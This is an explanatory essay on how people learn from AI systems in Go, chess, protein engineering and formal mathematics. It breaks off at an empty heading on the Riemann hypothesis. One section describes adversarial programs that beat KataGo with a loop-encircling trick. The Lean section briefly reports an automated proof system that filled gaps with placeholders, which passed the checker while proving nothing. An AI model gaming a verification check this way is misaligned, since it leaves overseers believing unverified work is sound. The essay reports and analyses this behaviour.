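Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied the first 200 moves of professional games, not just the opening. They measured tension, their term for how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo, another open-source program, to predict who would end up with each point, then added stones at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. This gave them a table of links between parts of the board, and the tension is the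 table's largest eigenvalue. If every link has strength w, four groups that form two separate pairs have a tension of w, while four groups that all depend on one another have a tension of 3w. A player can deal with the two pairs one at a time, but has to consider the four linked groups together.

Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. When the strongest programs play at equal strength, their games have slightly more tension than those of today's professionals. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because higher-ranked players have less tension in their games than lower-ranked ones. Beginners' games have the most of all, mainly because beginners get into messy fights at close quarters.

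These results suggest that professionals have changed more than their openings. But the rise began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with early programs such as Crazy Stone, which in 2008 still needed a head start of several stones against a professional. Professionals seem to have had little reason to copy the style of a program they could beat so easily, so something else probably started the change. Tension also measures style rather than skill. In balanced positions, people still made more and more errors as the middlegame went on, while programs made few throughout.

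### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

DeepMind's AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Researchers have tried to extract new chess ideas from the network and teach them to people.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers can recover many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. A different network may have less in common with human players. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied one that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers (stages of calculation), but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations, though the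 same concepts may still be there in a form that is harder to detect.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They first checked whether such concepts were likely to exist. One of AlphaZero's layers turns each chess position into 16,384 numbers, called activations. In this layer, positions from AlphaZero's own games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and positions from grandmasters' games in 7,857. The extra directions were a hint of new concepts, though a direction isn't necessarily a useful idea.

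They then looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated only 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other, so these positions were likely to involve things AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected.

In their method, a concept is a list of weights, v, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives the concept's score for a position. The method looks for weights that give the preferred line a score at least as high as those of the rejected lines at every step. For concepts that a good plan avoids, it reverses the comparison. Of the lists that meet this condition, it picks the list with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which makes most of the weights zero.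 For example, suppose a position in the preferred line has the activations (5, 2, 1) and one in a rejected line has (1, 2, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so the first activation alone distinguishes the lines.

Schut and colleagues checked which of these candidate concepts were useful for teaching, using an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as the student. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. If it learned no more than it would have from random positions in AlphaZero's games, they dropped the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

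The researchers next tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They tried to rebuild each one by combining patterns from AlphaZero's games, and then by combining the same number of patterns from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns came closer to it, however many they used. This removed 27.1% of these concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both.

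Four grandmasters tried to learn the surviving concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, generally four puzzles per concept at each stage. They solved the first set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

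| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move, while AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. Black usually chases it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The only difference is that Black's pawn has moved one square, which weakens the defence of Black's king. White can later give up the queen, which chess players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total, and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

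The grandmasters called the ideas clever and hard to spot, and one described a plan as useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle but admit that their description may miss some of it. Michie's test is whether a machine's lessons improve people's performance. By that test, AlphaZero seems to have taught the grandmasters something that neither they nor the researchers could fully state.

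The evidence that it did so is fairly thin. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, it is at least 0.32. The gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it probably isn't just luck in which puzzles came up.

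But the study had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned from the first set to expect strange moves. A larger trial could test this by giving some players solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles before the second set. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that the best human players can learn some of what a self-taught machine has learned, even without a verbal explanation.

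The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another network, so the grandmasters might never have seen the concepts that no person could learn, if AlphaZero has any. Many of the discarded concepts were probably familiar, or useful only in a single position.

### How amateurs beat superhuman programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, rewarding it for winning games against a fixed copy. The trained program won more than 97% of these games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to beat any person. Yet amateurs could easily beat the program.

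Its main method was to let KataGo surround some of its stones with a connected loop, then slowly surround that loop from outside. A human player would notice that the loop was running out of empty points and rescue it. KataGo played elsewhere, still rating its win as almost certain, until it was too late to save the loop. The trick also worked on other superhuman programs without further training.

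Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy by studying the attacking program's games. He then won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo bot without any help from a computer. A machine had found a strategy that nobody had thought of, and a person understood it well enough to use it. The cause of KataGo's failure was much harder to find. One hypothesis was that the network judges a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone, and that the information goes round in circles when the stones form a loop.

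The fault was hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already trained it on examples of the attack, which stopped the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat the updated program 91% of the time. The researchers then put KataGo through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a new attacker still won 81% of its games. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network that can connect distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. This result makes it less likely that the fault comes only from passing information between neighbouring stones.

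Most of the successful new attacks still involved loops. Nearly two years after people understood the trick, researchers could warn other players about it in a sentence but couldn't reliably train a program to resist it.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He began each with two black stones on the board, a head start worth about 18 points of territory. He did so because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He thought three stones would give him the advantage.

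The other conditions also favoured him. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours for each game, with 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns, though it still examined a reported 26,000 variations in that time. In International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, Shin says he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with a two-stone handicap.

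He lost the first game. KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corners, and he said afterwards that it had made a month of preparation useless. KataGo took the lead after his 103rd move, and he resigned when he was almost 29 points behind.

In the second game he chose a long joseki that professionals had learned from programs. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that he followed more than 50 moves of it without an error. By the end of the joseki, a quarter of the board was settled, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game. He had planned to avoid fighting, but in the middlegame he cut a large white group in two and won the battle that followed. He won by 4.5 points. Two days later he won the third game by 11.5 points, and The Korea Times reported that his estimated chance of winning never dropped below 95%.

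The memorised joseki helped, as tuesdaybornwhale might have predicted, but Shin also had to know when to use it. He picked it because a settled corner suits a player who is already ahead, and he couldn't have learned that from a list of good moves. He then had to win a fight he couldn't have memorised.

The scores show roughly how far behind he still was. Shin started each game about 18.5 points ahead, so KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. Without the handicap, it would probably have won both. He lost the 14 points at a rate of only about a tenth of a point per move, which adds up to far too much over a whole game. These figures are approximate, since a player who is ahead will often give up points for safety. Three games are also too few to show that two stones is the right handicap, because a player with a 30% chance in each game would win at least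 two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and some analysts had thought beforehand that he might need six.

Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, said that without ten years of learning from AI, a human player would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. Nobody can test this, because every top professional today has trained with the programs. But he is probably right that players have improved, given that the gap narrowed after 2017 and given the way Shin won the second game.

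The Korea Times also reports that the gap between top players and programs has kept growing since 2016. If so, people are further behind than when they started learning from the machines ten years ago. They can still understand some of the machines' moves. After the first game, Shin said that KataGo's strange second move had probably been a mistake worth about one point, but he hadn't been able to take advantage of it during the game.

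## Protein engineering: useful molecules before explanations

A Go player puzzled by a machine's move can play the position out, because people invented the game and know all its rules. Protein engineers don't have that advantage. Even before they used machine learning, they were making useful molecules they couldn't explain.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. A gene specifies their order. The chain folds, and its folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme holds the reacting molecules in a pocket called the active site, where a few well-placed amino acids catalyze the reaction.

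To design an enzyme from theory, a chemist has to predict both the fold and the chemistry. Physicists know the forces involved, but a protein has thousands of atoms that attract and repel one another and the surrounding water. These effects nearly cancel out, so a small error in the sum can lead to a wrong prediction about whether the chain folds. Even an enzyme with the right fold may not work, because moving one amino acid in the active site by less than the width of an atom can stop the reaction. In her Nobel lecture, *Innovation by Evolution*, the chemical engineer Frances Arnold (2018) compared DNA to a symphony that people can read, write and edit but can't compose.

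### Too many sequences to search

Trying every possible protein is out of the question. A chain of 300 amino acids has 20 options at each position, which makes 20³⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁰, possible sequences. But if we start from a protein that already exists, the numbers near it are much smaller:

- one change: 300 × 19 = 5,700 variants
- two changes: (300 × 299 / 2) × 19² ≈ 16 million variants
- three changes: about 31 billion variants

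The number of possible variants then grows quickly with the number of changes. One copy each of all the variants with 17 changes, which affect less than 6% of the chain, would together weigh more than the Earth.

Most protein sequences are useless. *Advancing genetic engineering with active learning*, a 2025 review, gives estimates of the share that work, ranging from one in 10¹¹ to one in 10⁷⁷. Even the highest estimate rules out picking sequences at random, because a laboratory testing 4,000 at a time would need about 25 million rounds to expect a single success.

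Evolution faced the same odds. In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith compared it to a game in which a player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step has to be a word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. If working proteins are one amino acid change away from other working proteins, evolution can move from one to the next without passing through any that don't work. Arnold reasoned that a chemist could do the same.

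### Three rounds with subtilisin

Subtilisin E is a bacterial enzyme that cuts up other proteins. It works well in water but loses almost all its activity in dimethylformamide, or DMF, a solvent that chemists use for reactions that won't run in water. Chen and Arnold (1993), in *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments*, set out to recover that activity. Each round of their method had four steps:

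1. Copy the enzyme's gene by a process that makes occasional random mistakes.
2. Put the copies into bacteria, so that each colony produces its own version of the enzyme.
3. Test the enzymes on plates that contain DMF and casein, a milk protein. A working enzyme digests the casein and leaves a visible halo.
4. Take the gene from the colony with the largest halo and start again.

They began with a variant that had four helpful changes from earlier experiments. After three rounds and about 4,000 colonies, they had an enzyme with ten. The table gives each version's efficiency on one test molecule. Efficiency here measures how fast an enzyme works when the molecule is scarce, in thousands per molar per second.

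| Enzyme | Changes | In water | In 20% DMF | In 40% DMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0 | 38 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Starting variant | 4 | 249 | 32 | 7.5 |
| After three rounds | 10 | 274 | 99 | 21 |

In 40% DMF, the final enzyme was about 130 times as efficient as the natural one. With a different test molecule in 60% DMF it was 256 times as efficient, and this is the figure people usually quote. It covers all ten changes, though. The three rounds themselves improved the enzyme about threefold in 40% DMF, and the four earlier changes account for the rest. (Arnold's lecture also remembers the result a little generously. It describes the final enzyme as performing as well in 60% DMF as the natural one does in water, but the 1993 measurements put it at about a third of that.)

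Three rounds produced a threefold gain, and the method can be repeated without anyone knowing why a change helps. But it needs a good test. Arnold's first rule was "You get what you screen for", and it applies equally to a network that learns from a reward.

### What Chen and Arnold could explain

Directed evolution shows unusually clearly how checking, tracing and grasping differ. Chen and Arnold could check the enzyme by measuring its activity. They could also trace its history, since they knew all ten changes and how each had entered the enzyme. But Arnold said in the lecture that they couldn't explain how changes in the loops around the active site helped the enzyme work in solvent, let alone plan those changes.

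The individual changes were hard to interpret even after Chen and Arnold had made each one separately. In 20% DMF, three of the six new changes did almost nothing alone. All three had appeared in the same round as a fourth change that clearly helped. They may have stabilized the enzyme or helped it in stronger solvent, or they may have appeared alongside the useful change without contributing anything.

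The six changes also interfered with one another. If each had kept its separate effect, together they would have made the enzyme about ten times as efficient in 20% DMF, but the actual gain was about threefold. Biologists use the term epistasis when the effect of one change depends on which others are present. It is a major reason proteins are hard to design, because a chemist can't work out which changes to combine from a complete list of good single ones.

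Chen and Arnold did learn something general that suggested where to look next time. All ten changes were on one face of the enzyme, in surface loops that vary a lot between natural relatives, and seven of the changes already occurred in some of those relatives. Twenty-five years later, Arnold said that chemists still struggle to explain such changes and can't reliably predict them.

### Why Dennett used Arnold's work

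Book Summaries reports that the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* discusses Arnold's work alongside machine learning. The work presumably suited Dennett because chemists get a competent enzyme from a process that involves no comprehension, and they don't need to comprehend the enzyme themselves. Dennett also influenced Arnold, who credits him in her lecture with the conceptual framework that helped her explain the power of evolution to others.

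Manufacturers now use evolved enzymes in everyday products such as laundry detergent. In Bloomberg Opinion's *Chemists’ Nobel-Worthy Idea* (2018), the chemist Steve Benner says that he and his colleagues would like to be intelligent designers, and that Arnold's genius was to realise human theory wasn't good enough to do that.

Some of Arnold's best work in directed evolution depended on understanding a good deal of chemistry. In 2012 members of her laboratory noticed that a reactive form of iron in one family of enzymes resembled something chemists use to build three-carbon rings, a reaction unknown in biology. They gave the enzymes a synthetic ingredient that might trigger the reaction. It occurred weakly, and directed evolution then made it efficient. As Arnold puts it, "Directed evolution can innovate when the innovation is already present." According to Book Summaries, Dennett's chapter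 holds that directed evolution gets to places that rational design could never reach. "Never" seems too strong, because somebody in Arnold's laboratory first had to guess where to look.

None of this was machine learning. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Arnold compares the method to breeding cats and dogs. Researchers select among real molecules in a laboratory, and no program adjusts any numbers. Only the winning gene passes from one round to the next. Chen and Arnold screened 4,000 colonies and rejected nearly all of them, and the method made no use of whatever those failures might have revealed about the enzyme.

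### Learning from the losers

A machine-learning model can learn from every variant in a round, including those failures, and predict which untested ones are worth making. Arnold's group had tried this years earlier to find heat-tolerant enzymes, and got one that withstood temperatures about 5°C higher than any previously known member of its family could.

Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, applied the idea to a problem they chose because it would be hard to solve with ordinary directed evolution. They wanted a protein from a heat-loving microbe to build a three-carbon ring. The product comes in two forms, with two of its parts either on the same side of the ring or on opposite sides. The starting protein turned about 40% of the ingredients into product, but about 12% into the form they wanted.

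Researchers picked five amino acids in an enzyme's active site that earlier work had shown to matter. Five positions with 20 options each allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. Changing one position at a time produced nothing much better, and combining the best single changes didn't work either.

So they made random variants with all five positions changed, and measured 216 of them. They trained a group of small neural networks to predict the result from the five amino acids, then used a program to choose 90 new variants to test. The program drew a plausible score for each variant from its predicted range and picked the highest draws. This favoured variants with high predicted scores but also included some that the networks were unsure about. If variant A has a predicted score of 60, give or take 2, and variant B has 50, give or take 20, B would get the higher draw about 31% of the time,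 whereas a program that always took the higher prediction would never test B.

Nearly a third of the first 90 picks were better than anything in the random batch. The best had a total yield of 93%, with a 12:1 ratio of the right form to the wrong one. The team then added the new results to the model, and a second set of 90 included a variant with a total yield of 99% and a ratio of 14:1. The yield of the right form rose from 12% to 93%, with only about 0.01% of the combinations tested.

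None of the changes in the winning variant had looked promising alone. An engineer who kept the best single change and moved on would probably have missed that combination. Yang and colleagues didn't run a full conventional campaign in the laboratory, but they simulated both methods on two other proteins for which researchers had measured nearly all of 160,000 variants. The model-guided search generally did better than the average conventional one.

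Machine learning made the search much more efficient here. The networks predict that the five changes work together, and the experiment confirms it, but neither explains the chemistry behind it. People had also used their knowledge to choose those five positions, which cut the search from more sequences than there are atoms in the universe to 3.2 million. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a 2026 review, still lists the lack of mechanistic explanations among the barriers in the field.

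### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold solves a different problem: predicting from a protein's sequence what shape the chain will fold into. Biologists used to need months or years of experiments to find out. AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, matched experimental accuracy for a large share of proteins.

AlphaFold gets much of its information from comparing a protein with its relatives in other species. Suppose position 40 usually carries a positive charge and position 112 a negative one, but in species where position 40 has become negative, position 112 has become positive. The two positions probably touch, since opposite charges attract and a change in only one would have pushed them apart. With enough such clues, a program can work out much of the protein's shape. AlphaFold learned to combine them from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had determined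 by experiment.

AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, according to the 2026 review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. It starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible arrangement.

On one standard test, it placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their experimental position without any information about where they bind. The best earlier program placed 38% that accurately. When researchers supplied the binding site, it scored over 93%, and a traditional program that calculates physical forces scored about 60%.

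The program that learned from examples beat the one built on people's knowledge of physics, which fits the pattern Sutton described. But AlphaFold also depends on decades of experiments by people who wanted to understand proteins, and on its designers' knowledge of evolution, which explained why comparing related proteins would help.

### Proteins that never evolved

A protein language model learns from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Training hides some of the amino acids and adjusts the network to predict them from the rest. To predict them well, the network has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together, and these patterns reflect what natural selection has allowed.

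One such model, ESM3, works with a protein's structure and function as well as its sequence. In 2025 its developers at EvolutionaryScale published a new fluorescent protein they had designed with it. The protein differs from its closest known relative at 96 of its 229 amino acids. Directed evolution, at one or two changes a round, would have needed dozens of rounds to make that many changes, and each round would have had to produce a working protein.

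Other programs design a shape first. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, starts with a random arrangement of a protein's backbone and refines it into a plausible one. A second network proposes sequences that might fold into that shape, and researchers typically use AlphaFold or a similar program to choose which to make. In January 2025 the laboratory and its collaborators reported that small proteins designed this way stick to toxins in cobra venom and protected mice from otherwise lethal doses.

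A few years ago, enzymes designed from scratch were usually weak and needed a lot of laboratory evolution to become useful. In 2025 Baker's group described much better ones, which break a common kind of chemical bond and have folds unlike those of natural enzymes that do the same job. The shapes they examined matched the designs to within an ångström.

Designing these enzymes still took human understanding as well as prediction. The chemists could specify which amino acids should carry out the reaction and how they should be arranged because biochemists had spent decades working out how natural enzymes of this kind function. The networks then designed a protein to hold that arrangement in place. Nobody could have worked out the supporting sequence from theory, but people do understand how the catalytic part works.

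### Destroying the binding site

A program can predict protein shapes accurately without having learned the physics that produces them. One way to test whether it has learned the physics is to change a protein so that the original prediction would be physically wrong, and see whether the new prediction differs. The difference between predicting shapes and knowing the physics is close to Judea Pearl's distinction between noticing what goes together and knowing what an intervention would do.

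Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs. They started with a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. All four programs placed the ATP in its binding pocket, and AlphaFold 3's placement was off by only 0.2 ångströms.

The researchers then disrupted the pocket in three ways. First they replaced every amino acid that touches the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that holds the ATP in place. Next they used phenylalanine, a bulky, oily amino acid that should fill the pocket and push the ATP out. Finally they replaced each amino acid with one that has very different properties.

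With the glycines, all four programs still put the ATP in the same place. With the phenylalanines, the predictions shifted somewhat but stayed close to the old pocket, and two programs left the ATP entirely inside it. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. A second enzyme, which wasn't in the training data, gave similar results for the three programs that had placed its drug correctly to begin with.

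Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 pairs of a protein and a small molecule. Among its most confident predictions, 78% were correct for the undamaged proteins. When the proteins were deliberately damaged, between 42% and 52% still had the small molecule in its original position.

The programs did respond to some changes. When the researchers left a protein alone and altered a sugar that binds to it, blocking its attachment points one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory to see what they would do. But it is hard to believe that ATP would stay in a pocket full of phenylalanine, so the tests are good evidence that the programs often recognise a familiar protein instead of calculating the forces.

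*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) reports a similar test on whole proteins. The researchers changed between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins, choosing substitutions expected to destroy the fold. With 40% changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. With 20% changed, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a good prediction.

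They suspect that AlphaFold 3 relies on remembered templates. But in their tests, proteins with relatives in the training data behaved about the same as proteins without any, which makes simple memorisation less likely. Another possible cause is the training data, which included many examples of changes that leave a fold intact, because natural relatives often share a fold even when most of their amino acids differ. It included very few examples of changes that destroy a fold, because biologists can't easily determine the structure of a protein that doesn't fold.

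ESMFold, which relies on a protein language model instead of a comparison with related proteins, was more sensitive. For one protein with 40% of its amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3's prediction scored 0.75 for similarity to its original, while ESMFold's scored 0.29. A score below 0.5 counts as a different fold. ESMFold's result is closer to what we would expect from a ruined protein, but Feldman and colleagues say it is an open question whether ESMFold's new shapes are right.

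### Good predictions on new molecules

If these programs only remembered old answers, they should do badly on new ones. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. While looking for antiviral drugs, they had determined how hundreds of molecules bind to a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They ran the programs on 489 of these structures, none of which had been published.

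The programs AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a conventional program that scores physical forces. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on molecules unlike any in its training data as on more familiar ones, so it wasn't just looking up the nearest match.

AlphaFold 3 did much worse when the protein itself changed shape. In 19 of the real structures, part of the pocket had twisted to fit the molecule, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in four. In another 20, a loop had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and it predicted none of these. It also predicted eight twists that hadn't happened. Kim and colleagues think the programs have learned patterns of interaction rather than a deeper account of the physics. The sabotage results fit this view well.

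The test was also easier than it looks. Although the molecules were new, public databases already held structures of the protein with up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules. A drug company in the middle of a project is often in the same position, so the 70% figure is useful to it, but the figure is less informative about a protein that nobody has studied.

Together, the three studies suggest that the programs are very good at predicting proteins like the ones that exist, but unreliable at predicting the effects of disrupting one. That is a serious problem for protein design, where the sequences are new. Engineers often use AlphaFold to decide which designs to make, and if it predicts a good fold for a sequence that can't have one, they will choose bad designs. Feldman and colleagues note that some designs look well folded on the computer and then fail in the laboratory.

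### Familiar biology inside the models

Biologists have begun to study the networks themselves. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the original network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then compare the proteins that activate a feature to look for what they have in common.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that an earlier project, InterPLM, found thousands of features in the protein language model ESM-2 that match known biology, such as binding sites and recurring structural patterns. The newer ESMC model has a list of 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active for any one amino acid. The list includes 2,984 features for places where other molecules bind and 1,189 for catalysis. Nobody gave the network these categories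 during training, when it only filled in missing amino acids.

The counts call for some caution because GPT-5 wrote the descriptions of all 16,384 features, and a language model can produce a plausible description of almost anything. Experiments that alter a feature give stronger evidence. In *FoldSAE* (2025), researchers found features in RFdiffusion that correlated with helices, the spiral sections in many proteins. When they strengthened those features and blocked the ones associated with fewer helices, RFdiffusion designed proteins with more helices. This shows that the features affect the design, regardless of how we describe them.

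*Two Stages of Folding* (2026) examines in more detail how a prediction forms. It compares three structure predictors, including ESMFold, by copying internal activity from a run on one protein into a run on another and checking whether the predicted fold changes. In all three, the network first determines a local shape, such as a helix or a hairpin, mostly from the sequence. Later stages refine the distances between pairs of amino acids. A structural biologist would recognise the mechanisms that produce a hairpin.

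This is consistent with the sabotage tests. A network could learn real rules about which sequences form hairpins and still have no good rule for when a pocket stops binding ATP. "Learning the physics" covers many separate abilities, and a network may have some without the others.

*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) maps how features in ESMFold influence one another and reports that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. The other 27% could be mistakes in the map, quirks of the network or biology that nobody has noticed yet. Telling them apart requires experiments on proteins.

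Discoveries from such features have been modest so far. InterPLM reports a feature that responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern typical of one family of enzymes. The feature also responded strongly to a protein whose entry in a major database didn't mention the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the protein has it. This shows that a network's features can point to useful facts about real proteins, but the finding filled a gap in a catalogue and biologists already knew about the Nudix box.

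*From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects that this kind of research explains the model and not the world. In its best example, researchers examined a network trained on gene activity and found that its internal connections reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Even a perfect explanation of such a network would explain only those correlations. Networks of this kind also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of changing a gene's activity.

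The objection is right about what a feature proves by itself, but it is less convincing as a reason to give up, because a feature can suggest an experiment that nobody would have thought of. A biologist who finds a strange feature in a protein model can change the matching amino acids in a real protein and measure what happens. With AlphaZero, researchers could check whether grandmasters had learned a concept only by seeing whether they chose AlphaZero's moves.

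### How far testing can replace explanation

In protein engineering, it is not much of a problem that prediction is ahead of explanation, because researchers can check in a test tube whether each enzyme works without knowing why it does or trusting the network that suggested it. Arnold couldn't explain her enzymes in 1993 either, and AlphaFold has since given biologists structures that make such questions easier to study.

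Still, a test can miss flaws that nobody thought to measure. One of the ten changes in Chen and Arnold's enzyme, by itself, cut the time the enzyme took to lose half its activity in warm solvent from six hours to less than ten minutes. The change got through because they tested the plates for activity and not directly for durability. Other changes happened to make the enzyme sturdier and cancelled the damage, but Chen and Arnold knew this only because they measured durability later.

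A detergent company can accept that kind of risk because it can test its product on many shirts before selling it. Drug developers have a harder time because some side effects appear only in a few patients or after several years. If they could explain how a designed protein acts on the body, they would know which side effects to look for rather than having to find out from patients.

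## Mathematics: proofs that are checked but not understood

A valid mathematical proof covers every case, including ones nobody has imagined, whereas a laboratory test catches only the kinds of flaw somebody thought to look for. A computer can now confirm that a proof is valid without anyone reading it. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems with proofs checked this way, and mathematicians knew some of them were correct before they knew how the arguments worked.

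### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof is a proof in code that leaves out no steps, so a program can check all of it. Most recent ones use Lean, a programming language that began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Here is a complete Lean proof:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop)
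    (h₁ : P → Q) (h₂ : Q → R) (p : P) : R :=
  h₂ (h₁ p)
```

The first two lines state the theorem. P, Q and R stand for any three claims. If P implies Q (h₁), Q implies R (h₂) and P is true (p), then R is true.

The third line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So h₁ p is a proof of Q, and applying h₂ to it gives a proof of R, as the statement requires. If the last line were h₂ p, Lean would reject it, because h₂ takes a proof of Q and p is only a proof of P.

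A small program called the kernel does this checking. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares it to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing the business. Mathematicians rarely write out every step, so a much larger part of Lean expands their shorthand and the kernel checks the result. The kernel should catch any mistakes the larger part makes.

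So anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, however long it is. They still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel can't check whether these express what mathematicians meant. The Lean reference manual treats "does the theorem have a valid proof" and "what does the theorem statement mean" as separate questions. If a theorem about prime numbers included the assumption 1 = 2, a very short but worthless proof would pass, because anything follows from a contradiction.

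In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an automated attempt to translate the disproof into Lean. Lean's libraries lacked some of the number theory the proof needed, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checker but proved nothing. Another team completed the translation, but only by listing the two deepest results as assumptions, which is legitimate as long as readers notice them.

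### Earlier proofs by computer

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, the first famous proof for which a computer was essential. The theorem says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and used a computer to rule out each one. Nobody could repeat that work by hand. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes how confidence in the result grew gradually, helped by a simpler proof that still needed a computer. A fully formal version followed in 2005.

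The Kepler conjecture gave mathematicians a stronger reason to want formal proofs. The conjecture is that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that relied partly on computer calculation. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. In January 2003, Hales announced a project to write a formal proof, and he finished it in August 2014.

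In both cases people devised the argument and knew what each calculation was for. The computer did the calculations, which were too long for people to do themselves.

### The Riemann hypothesis

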